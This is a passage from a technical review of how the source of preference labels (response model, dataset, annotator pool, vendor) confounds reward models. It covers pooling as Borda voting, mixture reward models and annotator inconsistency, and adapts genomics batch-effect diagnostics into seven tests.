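| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.37 | −0.05 | 0.12 |
| DeBERTa | 0.18 | Not measured | 0.10 |

Squaring a correlation gives a rough measure of the variation it accounts for, so an average correlation of about 0.1 accounts for roughly 1% of the variation in the ranking of scores. The team gives a range of 4% to 16% for the individual models with the strongest correlations. The largest value in the table, 0.37, corresponds to about 14%.

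All five reward models had their highest positive correlation with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, though none of them was built on it, so a preference for their own base model can't be the main explanation. Their training data may have contained similar writing, since public preference datasets include many responses from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. But responses typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct may also have been better on average. The measure controls for general predictability but not for quality, so an accurate reward model would correlate with any style that good answers tend to share.

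Another reason for caution is that the correlations with style combine responses to different prompts. Much of the variation in a reward model's scores can lie between prompts, where it doesn't affect the choice of a response. On one set of responses, Fein and colleagues found that the correlation between score and length had an average size of 0.316 across all prompts combined but only 0.10 among responses to the same prompt. The correlations with style might also be smaller among responses to the same prompt.

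### Features that win in one dataset and lose in another

The source can also matter because people in different datasets reward different things. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, looked for such differences without choosing the features in advance. They represented each response as a list of numbers and, for each pair of responses, subtracted one list from the other. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a neural network that reconstructs its input from a small number of active features, to break these differences down into features that people could name. They estimated which of these features made people more likely to prefer a response.

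Their method separates the preferences that a dataset can measure from those that its annotators express. For example, if the two responses in every pair are equally humorous, the labels can't show whether the annotators prefer humour.

A few features accounted for most of the predictable part of people's choices across seven datasets. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, a workshop paper that used the same approach on six datasets, reports that five to ten concepts accounted for much of it. Some features had opposite effects in different datasets. For example, Reddit users preferred informal responses and jokes, while annotators in HH-RLHF and PRISM tended to reject them.

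Movva and colleagues also found that Arena users tend to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. In HH-RLHF's harmlessness comparisons, by contrast, the less harmful reply is supposed to win. By the same reasoning as in the length example, if the two datasets were mixed, their proportions would influence what a reward model learned about refusals. The researchers did show that relabelling the harmful Arena examples improved safety by 37% without reducing general performance.

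These differences between datasets don't always reflect differences between people. The same person could prefer a joke in response to a question on Reddit but reject it in a conversation about grief. However, tastes also vary within a single dataset. When Movva and colleagues gave each annotator in Community Alignment separate weights for subjective features, predictions improved.

The exact list of features may depend on the implementation. Verhoeven and colleagues rebuilt the method for PRISM and Community Alignment and had difficulty reproducing the published features, even after trying several ways of representing the responses. Many of their features were nearly identical to one another.

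### How large the effects are

The measured effects range from slight to moderate, but the studies use measures that can't be converted into one another. The average correlation with a model's style is small, while response origin was the largest influence on predictions in PRISM. None of these studies measured how much a language model's behaviour changes because its reward model has learned a source, which is what a developer would most want to know.

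Even a weak correlation between score and style can have a larger effect once a developer selects responses by score. Suppose that, among responses to the same prompt, scores and a style measure follow a joint normal distribution. If a developer generates 16 responses and keeps the one with the highest score, its score will average about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. Its style measure will average 0.18 standard deviations above the mean if the correlation is 0.1, and 0.65 if it is 0.37. This derivation treats correlations measured across prompts as if they also held within each prompt, which may overstate them. Training a language model against the scores can shift style further than choosing among 16 responses.

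The evidence is also uneven across kinds of source.

| Kind of source | Closest public evidence about reward models | Other possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Response origin | In PRISM, predictions were worst when a usually favoured model lost | Such choices are harder to predict anyway |
| Training mixture as a whole | Reward models trained on the Tulu mixture favoured Tulu's responses | The mixtures also differ in judges, prompts and size |
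| Instructions | Reward models failed on HH-RLHF when the objective no longer matched the type of prompt | GPT-3.5 supplied the mismatched labels |
| Collection wave | Community Alignment's second wave was harder to predict | Wave and education nearly coincide |
| Prompt collection | Classifiers recognise it, but nobody tested whether reward models use it | Not applicable |
| Annotator pool | No comparison of pools on the same pairs | Not applicable |
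| Vendor | None | Not applicable |

The evidence is strongest for response origin, partly because it is easy to study. Many public datasets record which model wrote each response, and anyone can generate new responses from an open model. Testing the effect of an annotator pool requires labels from different groups of people on comparable pairs and a record of who gave each label.

The most important missing evidence is about vendors, because developers choose them and pay them for labels. PRISM and Community Alignment have detailed information about users, but the experiments on them didn't compare vendors. HelpSteer3-Preference names its vendors, but vendor and language coincide, so their effects can't be separated. Public data therefore can't yet show whether reward models learn a vendor's habits, or how much it would matter if they did.

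## Whether a source difference is error or real preference

If researchers showed that a reward model had learned one vendor's habits, the developer would still have to decide whether to remove those habits. The vendor's annotators may have judged badly or wanted something different, and the labels alone often look the same either way. Either could explain why reward models poorly predicted the choices of the second recruitment wave in Community Alignment.

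### Four reasons why two pools disagree

Suppose someone with a common cold asks a chatbot what to take. One answer recommends rest, fluids and paracetamol if the fever rises, and another recommends five days of antibiotics, which don't work against cold viruses. A pool of clinicians picks the first answer and a pool of lay people picks the second. At least four things could explain this difference, separately or together, and each calls for a different response.

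| Cause | In the example | How to check | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Lay annotators skim the answers and pick the one that sounds more like a prescription | Show the same pair again later, in the other order | Discard unreliable labels or give them less weight |
| Different instructions | Clinicians choose the correct advice, lay people the advice they would follow | Give both pools the same question | Relabel under one question, or treat the two as separate objectives |
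| Different expertise | Lay people don't know that antibiotics fail against viruses | Supply the missing fact and ask again | Use clinicians' labels for accuracy and lay labels for clarity |
| Different values | Lay people know this, but want antibiotics in case the diagnosis is wrong | See whether the disagreement survives the other checks | Keep both preferences and decide openly how to weight them |

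*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) makes a simpler distinction. It filters out logically inconsistent labels as errors and treats other differences in judgement as real ambiguity that its reward model should represent. This leaves out the third row of the table, because people who lack a fact can still label consistently.

The size of the disagreement can also help identify its cause. Random clicking moves a pool's choices towards an even split, so it cannot explain why a pool consistently prefers the opposite answer. A shared shortcut, such as always choosing the answer that names a drug, could explain this.

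### Choosing antibiotics in Bangalore

The two answers about the cold come from a study by Raghunath, Thies and Jain (2026), *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict*. They showed pairs of chatbot transcripts to 100 people at a large campus in Bangalore, including researchers, drivers and kitchen staff. The transcripts covered a cold, a toddler's diarrhoea and a tension headache. Both chatbots reached the same correct diagnosis, but one followed clinical guidelines and the other recommended a treatment that is common in India but that guidelines advise against, such as an injection for the headache.

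A majority preferred the chatbot that departed from the guidelines. On a scale from 0 to 1, preference for guideline advice was 0.64 among people with a degree and 0.28 among people whose education ended at school.

Carelessness is a poor explanation for that gap, since random choices would have brought both groups close to 0.5. A researcher also stayed with each participant, and changing the order of the transcripts made no significant difference. Instructions can't explain the gap either, because everyone answered the same question about which advice they would accept. They could, however, explain a disagreement between these participants and a pool of clinicians whom a developer had asked which advice was correct. (No pool of clinicians judged the transcripts, though two physicians helped to write them.)

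To test whether an explanation would change people's choices, the team showed another 100 people the guideline answer with a short note added. For the cold, the note explained that antibiotics treat bacterial infections. Preferences moved towards the guideline answer at both levels of education, which suggests that missing knowledge caused part of the original disagreement. The note also described the guideline treatment as "preferred to antibiotics", so some people may have deferred to that recommendation without learning from the explanation. Those who still chose antibiotics may have had different values or may have distrusted the chatbot.

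Clinicians and lay people may also judge the same answer on different qualities. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten lay people rated answers from three chatbots. The lay ratings were favourable throughout and hardly differed between chatbots. The ChatGPT answers that physicians rated as more accurate and complete tended to be harder for lay people to understand. This is weak evidence because there were so few raters, but it illustrates how one overall preference label can hide a disagreement that separate questions about accuracy and clarity would reveal.

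Lay people may be able to judge some medical answers. In *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages*, a panel of patients compared a chatbot's replies to cancer patients with physicians' replies. The panel found the two about equally trustworthy on questions about patient education, but on medical decisions it rated 49.5% of the physicians' replies "mostly trustworthy", compared with 11.7% of the chatbot's. The patients could tell the replies apart on medical decisions, though their ratings measured trust rather than accuracy.

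Annotators' beliefs about who wrote an answer can also affect their ratings. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* reports that online participants gave higher empathy ratings to medical answers they thought a physician had written, regardless of who had written them. If one vendor's interface named the author and another's did not, the two vendors' annotators could disagree even if they had the same knowledge and values.

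### Pooling labels is a kind of vote

*Distributional Preference Learning* gives the strongest theoretical argument for taking source differences seriously. It defines hidden context as anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input. All four causes of source differences (an annotator's identity, instructions, knowledge and mistakes) can be hidden context.

The paper proves that a Bradley–Terry model trained on such labels ranks responses by their Borda count, a score from voting theory. A response's Borda count is the average share of people who prefer it to each of the other responses. The proof assumes unlimited labels, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model that can give each response any score.

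In the cold example, suppose lay people supply 60% of the labels and clinicians 40%, and there are now three answers. One recommends antibiotics, one gives the guideline advice and explains why antibiotics won't help, and one gives the guideline advice with no explanation. Lay people rank them in that order. Clinicians rank the explained answer first, the unexplained one second and the antibiotics answer last.

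| Answer | Preferred to antibiotics | Preferred to explained advice | Preferred to unexplained advice | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Explained advice | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Unexplained advice | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to these percentages gives the explained advice the highest score, about 0.31 above antibiotics. The model therefore predicts that 58% of people prefer the explained advice to antibiotics, but only 40% do.

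Without the unexplained answer in the dataset, antibiotics would come first, by 60% to 40%. Adding an answer that everyone ranks below the explained advice therefore reverses the order of the other two. In this example the reversal favours the medically correct answer, but not because it is correct. In the same way, a developer who added or dropped a response-generating model could change which annotator pool's preferred answer ranks first, without noticing and without any annotator changing their mind.

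A pool can also gain from misreporting its preferences, a known weakness of Borda counts. If the lay people pretended to like the explained advice least, its count would drop to 40%, and antibiotics would win with 60%.

Pooling does less damage when people's differences are not systematic. Another theorem in the paper assumes that each person's departure from the average value of a response is random, independent and equally variable for every response. Under mild further conditions, the reward model then ranks responses by their average value. A pool that systematically likes prescriptions violates this assumption, whether from ignorance or from a considered view about risk.

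### Learning several preferences at once

If the differences are real, a reward model could represent them instead of averaging them. *Distributional Preference Learning* proposes a method that gives each response a range of possible scores, which is wide when people disagree about the response. The researchers used these ranges to calculate r², the share of the variation in scores that the text explains. In one version of the method, r² was 0.89 for HH-RLHF's helpfulness labels and 0.77 for its harmlessness labels, but 0.53 for the two combined. The method therefore detected the mixture of instructions without information about which instructions applied to which pair. However, a low r² could also result from widespread mistakes, which would widen the ranges too.

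The team then ranked responses by the low end of each range. In another version of the method, ranking this way reduced how often the reward model scored the harmful response higher on jailbreak prompts, from 32.1% to 13.4%, without changing its accuracy on helpfulness. This rule favours responses that nobody strongly dislikes. That makes sense for safety, but in a disagreement about taste it would give anyone with a strong objection a near-veto.

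A mixture reward model learns several separate scoring functions. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, write the chance that A beats B as

P(A preferred to B) = Σ_k w_k(x) · σ(r_k(x, A) − r_k(x, B)),

where r_k is the score given by hidden group k, and w_k(x) is that group's estimated share of the judgements on prompt x. They prove that when groups with different preferences supply the labels, a single Bradley–Terry model has some error that no improvement in its scoring function can remove. For the cold, a mixture with one scoring function for clinicians and another for lay people could reproduce all the percentages in the table, including the 40% that the single model gets wrong.

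The team first kept an existing reward model fixed and trained several scoring functions on top of it, without labelling which preference each pair reflected. It then learned how to weight the functions from 50 examples for each criterion and a description of what the user wanted. The results depended heavily on the training data.

| Training data | Test data | Single reward model | Mixture with user's criterion |
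|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | HelpSteer2 | 76.3% | 78.3% |
| RPR | RPR | 65.9% | 82.2% |
| Preference 700K | RPR | 80.0% | 81.1% |

RPR attaches a criterion to each comparison, such as humour or scientific rigour. The large gain in the second row came from a training set in which the team deliberately combined conflicting criteria. With Preference 700K, an ordinary mixture of public datasets, the gain was about one percentage point.

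In the HelpSteer2 and RPR training sets, the conflicting labels came from different criteria rather than different groups of people, so the experiments most resemble the case of different instructions. The experiments don't show that the method can recover the preferences of real annotator pools. Shen and colleagues also warn that a scoring function may learn a harmful preference, and suggest checking each one against safety data. A mixture trained on the cold example could accurately learn a scoring function that favors answers recommending antibiotics. That function would help predict what some people choose, but it would be dangerous to use it to advise them.

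Personalised reward models adapt to an individual user. This requires a reward model to use information about what the user wants, and *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) found that current reward models often fail to do so. The benchmark, published in May 2026, has 1,097 instances, each with four responses to one task that differ in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. For each response, language models wrote a prompt that made it the best of the four. For example, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, and another asks for an explanation of it for a safety workshop with teenagers.

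Of the 24 reward models that Zhou and Li tested, the best picked the intended response from four options 49.27% of the time (guessing would give 25%). The best accuracy on pairs was 69.97% (guessing would give 50%). Reward models evidently miss many preferences even when they are explicit in the prompt, so adding a user's background to the prompt may not be enough to personalise the scores.

The benchmark tests stated preferences about style and involved no annotator pools. Language models generated the prompts and responses and did most of the quality control, while people inspected a random 20% of the instances. Some of the reward models' errors may therefore reflect reasonable disagreement about which response best suits a prompt.

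### Labels without a stable preference behind them

All these methods assume that the labels contain preferences worth representing, but disagreement alone cannot establish that. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study from Malaysia, argues that people often disagree because several answers are valid. For instance, one person may say Malaysia became independent in 1957, when the Federation of Malaya gained independence, and another may say 1963, when Malaya joined with other territories to form Malaysia.

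In one study, 20 Malaysians judged responses to 107 prompts on locally sensitive topics. Three people judged each prompt's three responses and could accept as many as they liked. For 79% of prompts, a majority accepted at least two responses. But participants accepted 65% of all responses, and random acceptance at that rate would have produced the same result for about 80% of prompts. The 79% figure could therefore reflect either several valid answers or careless approval. The participants' written reasons are better evidence, because some gave a coherent local or practical case for a response that a single-winner rule would discard.

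Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue the opposite, that many labels reflect no stable preference. They draw on decades of survey research in which people gave opinions on subjects they had no view about, or changed their answers when the wording changed. They recommend excluding labels with no preference behind them, improving the questions when people form a preference on the spot, and fixing the task when it confuses people. They would use methods that represent diversity only on stable preferences.

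They looked for instability in PRISM and in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 annotators rated from 0 to 100 how harmful it would be to answer various prompts. They counted a person's ratings of two very similar items as inconsistent if the ratings differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, they found 44 cases where someone had inconsistently rated exactly the same response from the same model. One person gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the same exchange, "Hello" and "Hi there! How can I help you today?" They judged that 25 of the 44 cases reflected no real preference and 14 reflected preferences formed on the spot.

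PluriHarms compared pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words. Ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One annotator gave a harm rating of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version.

These findings concern ratings, and a person can become stricter or more lenient without changing which response they choose in a comparison. PRISM's users also saw several models' responses side by side in the first turn, so a greeting might have scored lower because it appeared next to a better one.

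### Filtering inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues also tested whether inconsistency affects the final labels. They sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy or child harm. For each annotator who had rated at least five prompts on a theme, they calculated

inconsistency = variance of the ratings within the theme / expected variance in a random set of the same annotator's ratings.

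A value near 1 means that the annotator's ratings vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. The team split the annotators at the median, and the more consistent half rated prompts as more harmful, by 13.2 points on average. The team then simulated a small labelling project by repeatedly drawing five annotators for each prompt and taking a majority vote, with 50 as the threshold for "harmful".

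Their main result is that filtering out the inconsistent annotators flipped the majority label for 18.6% of prompts. This is hard to reconcile with the appendix, where 17 labels flipped from the full group's majority when only the consistent half voted, and 11 flipped when only the inconsistent half voted. If 18.6% refers to the 17 flips, the simulation covered about 91 prompts. If it refers to all 28 flips, the simulation covered about 150 prompts, and filtering out the inconsistent annotators changed only about 11% of the labels.

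Whichever figure is right, a label can flip without being corrected. Prompts within a theme can differ greatly in severity. An annotator who rates a harmless question about privacy 10 and a request to stalk someone 90 tends to get a higher inconsistency score than one who rates everything about privacy around 80. The filter may therefore remove people who judge each prompt on its details, along with people who click carelessly. If those people are also more permissive, the filter would remove a real difference in preference by replacing their values with those of stricter annotators. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

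Consistency checks can miss differences in how annotators interpret the criteria. One annotator may understand "helpful" as informative and another as emotionally supportive, and each may apply their own reading consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing annotators about their interpretations and testing statistically whether some questions work differently for different groups.

### Errors that a whole pool might share

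Annotators could also agree with one another while all being affected by the same working conditions. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes that sustained stress may change what annotators reward. People who read distressing material for long periods may come to prefer replies that offer immediate comfort and affirm the user's feelings without reservation, whether or not those replies endorse the user's beliefs. This hypothesis is untested. The evidence of strain comes mostly from content moderation, and no one has shown that strain affects preference labels.

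If such a shift existed, it would affect the trained policy. Suppose a share f of the labels come from people under strain, and strain raises the chance of choosing the comforting reply by δ. The pooled chance then rises by f · δ. With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, it rises from 50% to 53%, and collecting more labels under the same conditions would not remove the shift. The Bradley–Terry model would give the comforting reply a reward advantage of 0.12. With β = 0.1 and only those two replies to choose between, the best policy would write the comforting one 77% of the time instead of 50%.

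Shared conditions could also make annotators' labels less independent. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give an example of 1,000 annotators in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between annotators in the same group. Their labels would contain as much information as those of 1,000 / (1 + 199 × 0.1), or about 48, independent annotators. The correlation makes estimates much less certain than they would be with 1,000 independent annotators, though it doesn't create the bias.

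Ordinary quality checks would miss such a shift, because annotators under the same strain would tend to agree with each other, and a reward model that had learned the shift would do well on held-out labels from the same pool. If the hypothesis is right, annotators should prefer comforting replies more as they see more distressing content. A vendor could test this with its work records. Preferences that stayed stable over time, after accounting for changes in topics, models and instructions, would count against the hypothesis.

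Even if the prediction proved correct, the affected labels might not be errors. A tired person really does want comfort at the time, and some chatbot users will be in a similar state. The labels would mislead a developer who wanted to know what people prefer in calmer conditions, or what helps them in the long run.

### What evidence can decide

Experiments can narrow down why the pools differ if they judge the same preference pairs. Showing annotators the same pair more than once measures how stable each person's choices are, and swapping the pools' instructions tests whether the wording caused the difference. Giving annotators relevant facts, preferably in neutral wording, tests the role of knowledge. Written reasons also help, although people sometimes invent a reason after choosing.

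Some questions also have answers that don't depend on any annotator. Clinical trials can show whether antibiotics cure a cold, so a developer can have good reason to overrule even a large majority of annotators about that. But lay people can judge better than clinicians whether an explanation is clear to lay people, so the developer should overrule the experts when the two groups disagree about clarity.

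Suppose that after all these checks, a third of well-informed people still want antibiotics in case the diagnosis is wrong. They accept the risk of side effects, but their choice also contributes to resistant bacteria that harm other people. One developer might follow each user's wishes, another might follow the average user's preference, and a third might let clinicians decide because of the harm to others. Collecting more labels would give a more precise measure of the disagreement, but it wouldn't show which policy is right. A developer who pools the labels has also chosen a policy. Under that policy, each group's influence depends on how many labels its vendor delivered and which other answers were in the comparison.

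## Tests for source confounding

Before deciding whether to keep an annotator pool's preferences, a developer has to check if the pools differ and if a reward model could learn the difference. Geneticists run the same checks on batches of data, and most of their diagnostics have a counterpart for preference data.

### How genomics diagnoses batch effects

Analysts usually begin with principal component analysis, which replaces thousands of gene readings with a few weighted sums called principal components. The first component captures as much of the variation between samples as possible, and each later one captures as much as possible of what remains. Analysts plot each sample by its first two components and colour it by batch. Across all samples, the scores on a component average zero. *Risk-conscious correction of batch effects* explains that batches of similar samples should therefore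 average about zero too, and that a batch effect shows up as a shift in a batch's average.

A visible shift can occur without confounding. In *Human embryonic stem cell-derived test systems for developmental neurotoxicity*, eight samples clustered apart from the rest of their group, and all eight were measured on a different day. But four were controls and four came from treated cells, so the measuring day was not confounded with the treatment.

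Other methods put a number on the share of variance due to batch. Reese (2013), in *The gPCA Package for Identifying Batch Effects in High-Throughput Genomic Data*, describes a version of principal component analysis that uses the batch labels to find the direction in which batches differ most. Its statistic is

δ = variance along that direction / variance along the first ordinary component.

A δ near 1 indicates a large batch effect. In an example with 500 samples and 1,000 measurements, δ was 0.57. Shuffling the batch labels 1,000 times almost never produced a value that high (p < 0.001).

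Neighbourhood tests check whether samples from different batches mix. Büttner, Miao and Theis (2018) introduced one called kBET for data on single cells. It picks cells at random, finds the cells with the most similar gene expression, and compares the mixture of batches among these neighbours with the mixture in the whole dataset. Suppose there are two equally large batches and each neighbourhood has 20 cells, so the expected split is 10 and 10. A split of 16 and 4 gives a chi-squared statistic of

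(16 − 10)² / 10 + (4 − 10)² / 10 = 7.2.

This value exceeds the usual threshold of 3.84, so kBET rejects the neighbourhood as badly mixed. A split of 13 and 7 gives 1.8 and passes. kBET's final score is the share of neighbourhoods it rejects.

That share can also rise for biological reasons. If one batch contains more immune cells, neighbourhoods of immune cells will be unbalanced even if the laboratory treated both batches identically. *Benchmarking atlas-level data integration in single-cell genomics* and *Systems spatiotemporal dynamics of traumatic brain injury at single-cell resolution* therefore run kBET separately within each cell type.

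Negative controls are genes that the biology under study should not affect. If their readings differ between batches, something else is probably responsible. *A new normalization for Nanostring nCounter gene expression data* (Molania, Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues, 2019) describes a lung cancer study that used 15 cartridges, with most of the normal samples on the last one, run a year after the rest. On that cartridge, the readings of housekeeping genes, which are supposed to be stable, fell markedly, while those of artificial molecules added to the samples stayed fairly constant. These molecules can reveal only problems that arise after they are added, so the cause probably lay in the samples or their earlier handling. It could also have been a real difference between normal and cancerous tissue, because tissue type and cartridge nearly coincided.

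*Statistical analysis of high-dimensional biomedical data* (Rahnenführer, De Bin and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes technical replicates, which are repeated measurements of the same sample, from biological replicates, which are measurements of different people or animals. Technical replicates show how much the measurement process varies, but they do not increase the number of people studied. They can reveal a difference between two batches only if the same sample is measured in both.

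### What plots miss

A plot of two components can hide a batch effect in the others. Büttner and colleagues applied one correction method to two batches of mouse stem cells and plotted the first two components. The next 13 components were still significantly correlated with the batch, so the correction had hidden the effect on the plot without removing it. Judging a plot by eye is also subjective, and a batch effect may be hard to see if the samples within each batch vary a lot.

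findBATCH, which Nyamundanda, Poudel and colleagues (2017) introduced in *A Novel Statistical Method to Diagnose, Quantify and Correct Batch Effects*, tests one component at a time. It first chooses how many components to keep, using a criterion that rewards a good fit and penalises complexity. It then models each sample's score on a component as a weighted sum of known variables, including the batch, plus random variation. For component k the test statistic is

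β_k / SE(β_k),

where β_k is the estimated effect of the batch and SE(β_k) is its standard error. findBATCH reports a batch effect if the 95% confidence interval for β_k excludes zero.

The team combined 70 breast tumour samples from three studies. findBATCH kept five components and found batch effects in the first, second and fourth. An ordinary plot of the first two components would not show the effect in the fourth. The team also combined two colorectal cancer datasets, one with only tumours and the other with tumours and normal tissue. Of nine components, the first two were associated with the batch and the first three with whether the tissue was cancerous. Discarding the first two components would therefore have removed biological information along with the batch effect.

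Testing more components makes a false alarm more likely. With five independent components and a 5% threshold for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, and with nine it is 37%. An analyst who treats any significant component as proof of a batch effect needs a stricter threshold for each one.

### Seven tests for preference data

The tests below use the text of a preference pair, records about its source, or the scores of a trained reward model, instead of thousands of gene readings.

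| Test | Closest diagnostic in genomics | Statistic | Status for preference data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Source classifier | Components coloured by batch | Accuracy above chance | Established for collections of conversations |
| 2. Metadata baseline | Association between batch and outcome | Accuracy in predicting labels without the text | Derivation |
| 3. Source-by-feature terms | findBATCH | Likelihood ratio | Derivation |
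| 4. Shared items | Technical replicates | Difference between pools on identical pairs | Transfer from genomics |
| 5. Held-out source | Training on one batch, testing on another | Accuracy lost by training on other sources | Established |
| 6. Edits to the apparent source | None of those above | Change in the reward model's scores | Derivation |
| 7. Permutation within prompt type | Shuffled batch labels | Share of shuffles with an equally large difference | Transfer from genomics |

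The earlier length example illustrates three of the tests. Suppose a developer has 1,000 preference pairs, each with a longer and a shorter answer of otherwise equal quality. Pool A judged 700 pairs and chose the longer answer 77% of the time (log-odds of +1.2). Pool B judged the other 300 and chose it 40% of the time (log-odds of −0.4).

### Test 1: can a classifier recognise the source?

The developer trains a classifier to predict the source of each pair and measures its accuracy on pairs it has not seen. All pairs from the same user should be in either the training set or the test set, or the classifier may recognise individual users. Running the test separately on the prompts and on the responses shows which contain information that identifies the source. The prompts matter most when the sources are annotator pools, and the responses matter most when the sources are response origins.

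Plain accuracy is misleading when sources differ in size. If pool A supplies 70% of the data and pool B supplies the rest, a classifier that always guesses pool A is right 70% of the time. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy for each pool, so the same classifier scores 50%.

If the developer assigns prompts from one collection to the two pools at random, the classifier will score about 50%, even though the pools have opposite tastes and the reward model will still learn a compromise of +0.66 for length. If pool A instead judges only coding questions and pool B only medical ones, the classifier will score close to 100%, and a reward model could learn a different taste for each subject. But the classifier would score just as well if both pools had the same taste, and recognising the pool would then do no harm.

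Being recognisable from its prompts is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a source to be a confounder. Suh and Chang's classifiers show that collections of conversations are often easy to recognise, but they do not show that the people in them judge responses differently.

The test is more informative if the developer trains a second classifier that sees both the text and which response won. If adding this label improves the prediction of a pair's source, the sources judge similar texts differently. In the example with randomly assigned prompts, the best guess is pool A when the longer answer won and pool B when the shorter one did. This is right for 77% of pool A's pairs and 60% of pool B's, so balanced accuracy rises from 50% to 68%. The increase is evidence of a source effect, but it does not show whether the effect is error or real preference. The test also cannot separate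 the effect of the pool from that of the subject if each pool judged only one subject, because the prompt alone already identifies the pool.

### Test 2: can metadata predict the label?

A developer can test for source confounding by fitting a simple classifier that predicts the preferred response from metadata alone, such as which models wrote the responses and the order in which the interface showed them. If the classifier's accuracy on new pairs is well above 50%, the labels are partly predictable without reading the responses.

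Some records, such as the vendor's name, are the same for both responses, so on their own they can't predict which response won if the order is random. They help only when combined with something that differs between the responses. For example, the vendor's name is useful alongside the name of the model that wrote each response if one vendor's annotators favour a particular model. The baseline should include such combinations.

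The pairs generated for Nemotron-Cascade are an extreme case, because the names of the weaker and stronger models would predict the label almost perfectly.

A positive result shows that a shortcut exists, but not that the reward model uses it or that the labels are wrong. The developer can test whether the model uses it on pairs where annotators preferred the response from the source that usually loses, as Verhoeven and colleagues did with PRISM. If the model does much worse on these pairs than annotators from the same pool do, it may be relying on response origin.

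### Test 3: does the source change what people reward?

This test fits two Bradley–Terry models and compares them. Let d_j be the difference between the two responses in feature j, such as length or number of headings. The simpler model gives each feature one weight:

log-odds = Σ_j β_j · d_j.

The larger model lets the weights vary by source:

log-odds = Σ_j (β_j + γ_js) · d_j,

where γ_js is the extra weight that source s places on feature j, and γ is zero for one reference source. There is no separate term for the source, because it would be the same for both responses and would cancel.

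The statistic is twice the difference between the models' log-likelihoods, which measure how well each model fits the labels. If each feature has the same weight in every source, the statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom for each extra weight.

In the length example, the longer answer wins 538 of pool A's 700 comparisons and 120 of pool B's 300. The simpler model predicts a 65.8% win rate for the longer answer in both pools, while the larger one predicts 76.9% in pool A and 40% in pool B. The statistic is about 123.5, far above the 5% threshold of 3.84. With a tenth as many pairs in the same proportions, it would still be about 12.

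A large value shows that the weights differ between sources, but not why they differ. If pool A judged only coding questions and pool B only medical ones, the statistic would be the same whether the difference came from the pools or the subjects. To separate the two, both models also need a term that lets the weight of length vary by subject. When pool and subject are completely confounded, as in this example, that term makes the source term redundant and the statistic becomes zero. When the pools' subjects partly overlap, the test still works but is less precise.

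Carelessness also produces different weights. If pool B had pool A's taste but was half as careful, all its weights would be half as large. The developer can compare the larger model with an intermediate one that has a single multiplier per source. Carelessness alone can't explain the length example, because pool B's weight has the opposite sign.

The threshold assumes that labels are independent, which they often aren't. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked each annotator to rank between four and nine responses to a prompt. A ranking of nine yields 36 comparisons. Comparisons from the same ranking were so correlated that shuffling them all into one dataset made the reward model overfit in a single pass. An analyst who treated the 36 comparisons as independent would also find too many differences between sources.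 The analysis should allow for correlations between labels from the same ranking or the same annotator.

The test covers only the features in the model. If the pools disagree about humour and the developer measured only length and layout, the test may find nothing.

### Test 4: do pools disagree about identical pairs?

Shared items are preference pairs that more than one annotator pool judges, so they serve as technical replicates. Because the pools judge identical text, differences in prompts or responses cannot explain a disagreement between them. All pools should see the responses in random order, and they should use the same interface if the aim is to compare the annotators.

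If each pool gives one label per pair, the test uses only the pairs on which the labels differ. Suppose the labels differ on 100 pairs, and pool A chose the longer answer on 80 of them. If the two pools were equally likely to choose the longer answer, the expected count would be 50, with a standard deviation of 5, so 80 is far too many to be chance.

With several labels from each pool, the developer can also compare agreement within and between pools. In the length example, if annotators judge independently and their pool's rate applies to every pair of responses, two annotators from pool A agree 64% of the time, two from pool B agree 52% of the time, and one from each agree 45% of the time. Agreement within a pool can't reveal a taste that the whole pool shares. Ouyang and colleagues found that their training annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time and those in a separate group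 agreed with one another 77.3% of the time. Those figures don't show whether the two groups wanted the same things.

The pools don't all have to judge the same items. Molania and colleagues explain that if some replicates link batches 1 and 2 and others link batches 2 and 3, adding the two differences gives the difference between batches 1 and 3. By analogy, adding the log-odds differences between pools A and B and between pools B and C gives the difference between A and C. If each link has an independent standard error of 0.1, the sum has a standard error of about 0.14. The number of shared items needed depends on the size of the difference that matters.

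Negative controls could help explain a disagreement, though this use of them is a proposal. If the two responses in a pair are identical, neither should win, so a pool that usually picks the one on the left has a position bias.

A difference on shared items shows that the pools judge the same text differently. It leaves open which judgement the developer should follow and whether the reward model has learned either one.

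### Test 5: does the reward model work on a new source?

In a held-out-source test, the developer trains the reward model on some sources and measures its accuracy on another. A random split puts pairs from every source into both the training and test sets, so source-specific patterns the model has learned can still raise its test accuracy.

In the length example, a reward model that can use only length always picks the longer answer if trained on pool A and the shorter answer if trained on pool B.

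| Training data | Accuracy on pool A | Accuracy on pool B |
|---|---|---|
| Pool A | 77% | 40% |
| Pool B | 23% | 60% |
| 70% pool A, 30% pool B | 77% | 40% |

A random split of the mixture gives 66% accuracy, which hides the difference between pools. Reporting accuracy separately for each pool would show that difference with no extra work. To predict accuracy on a source missing from the data, the developer has to hold out a whole source.

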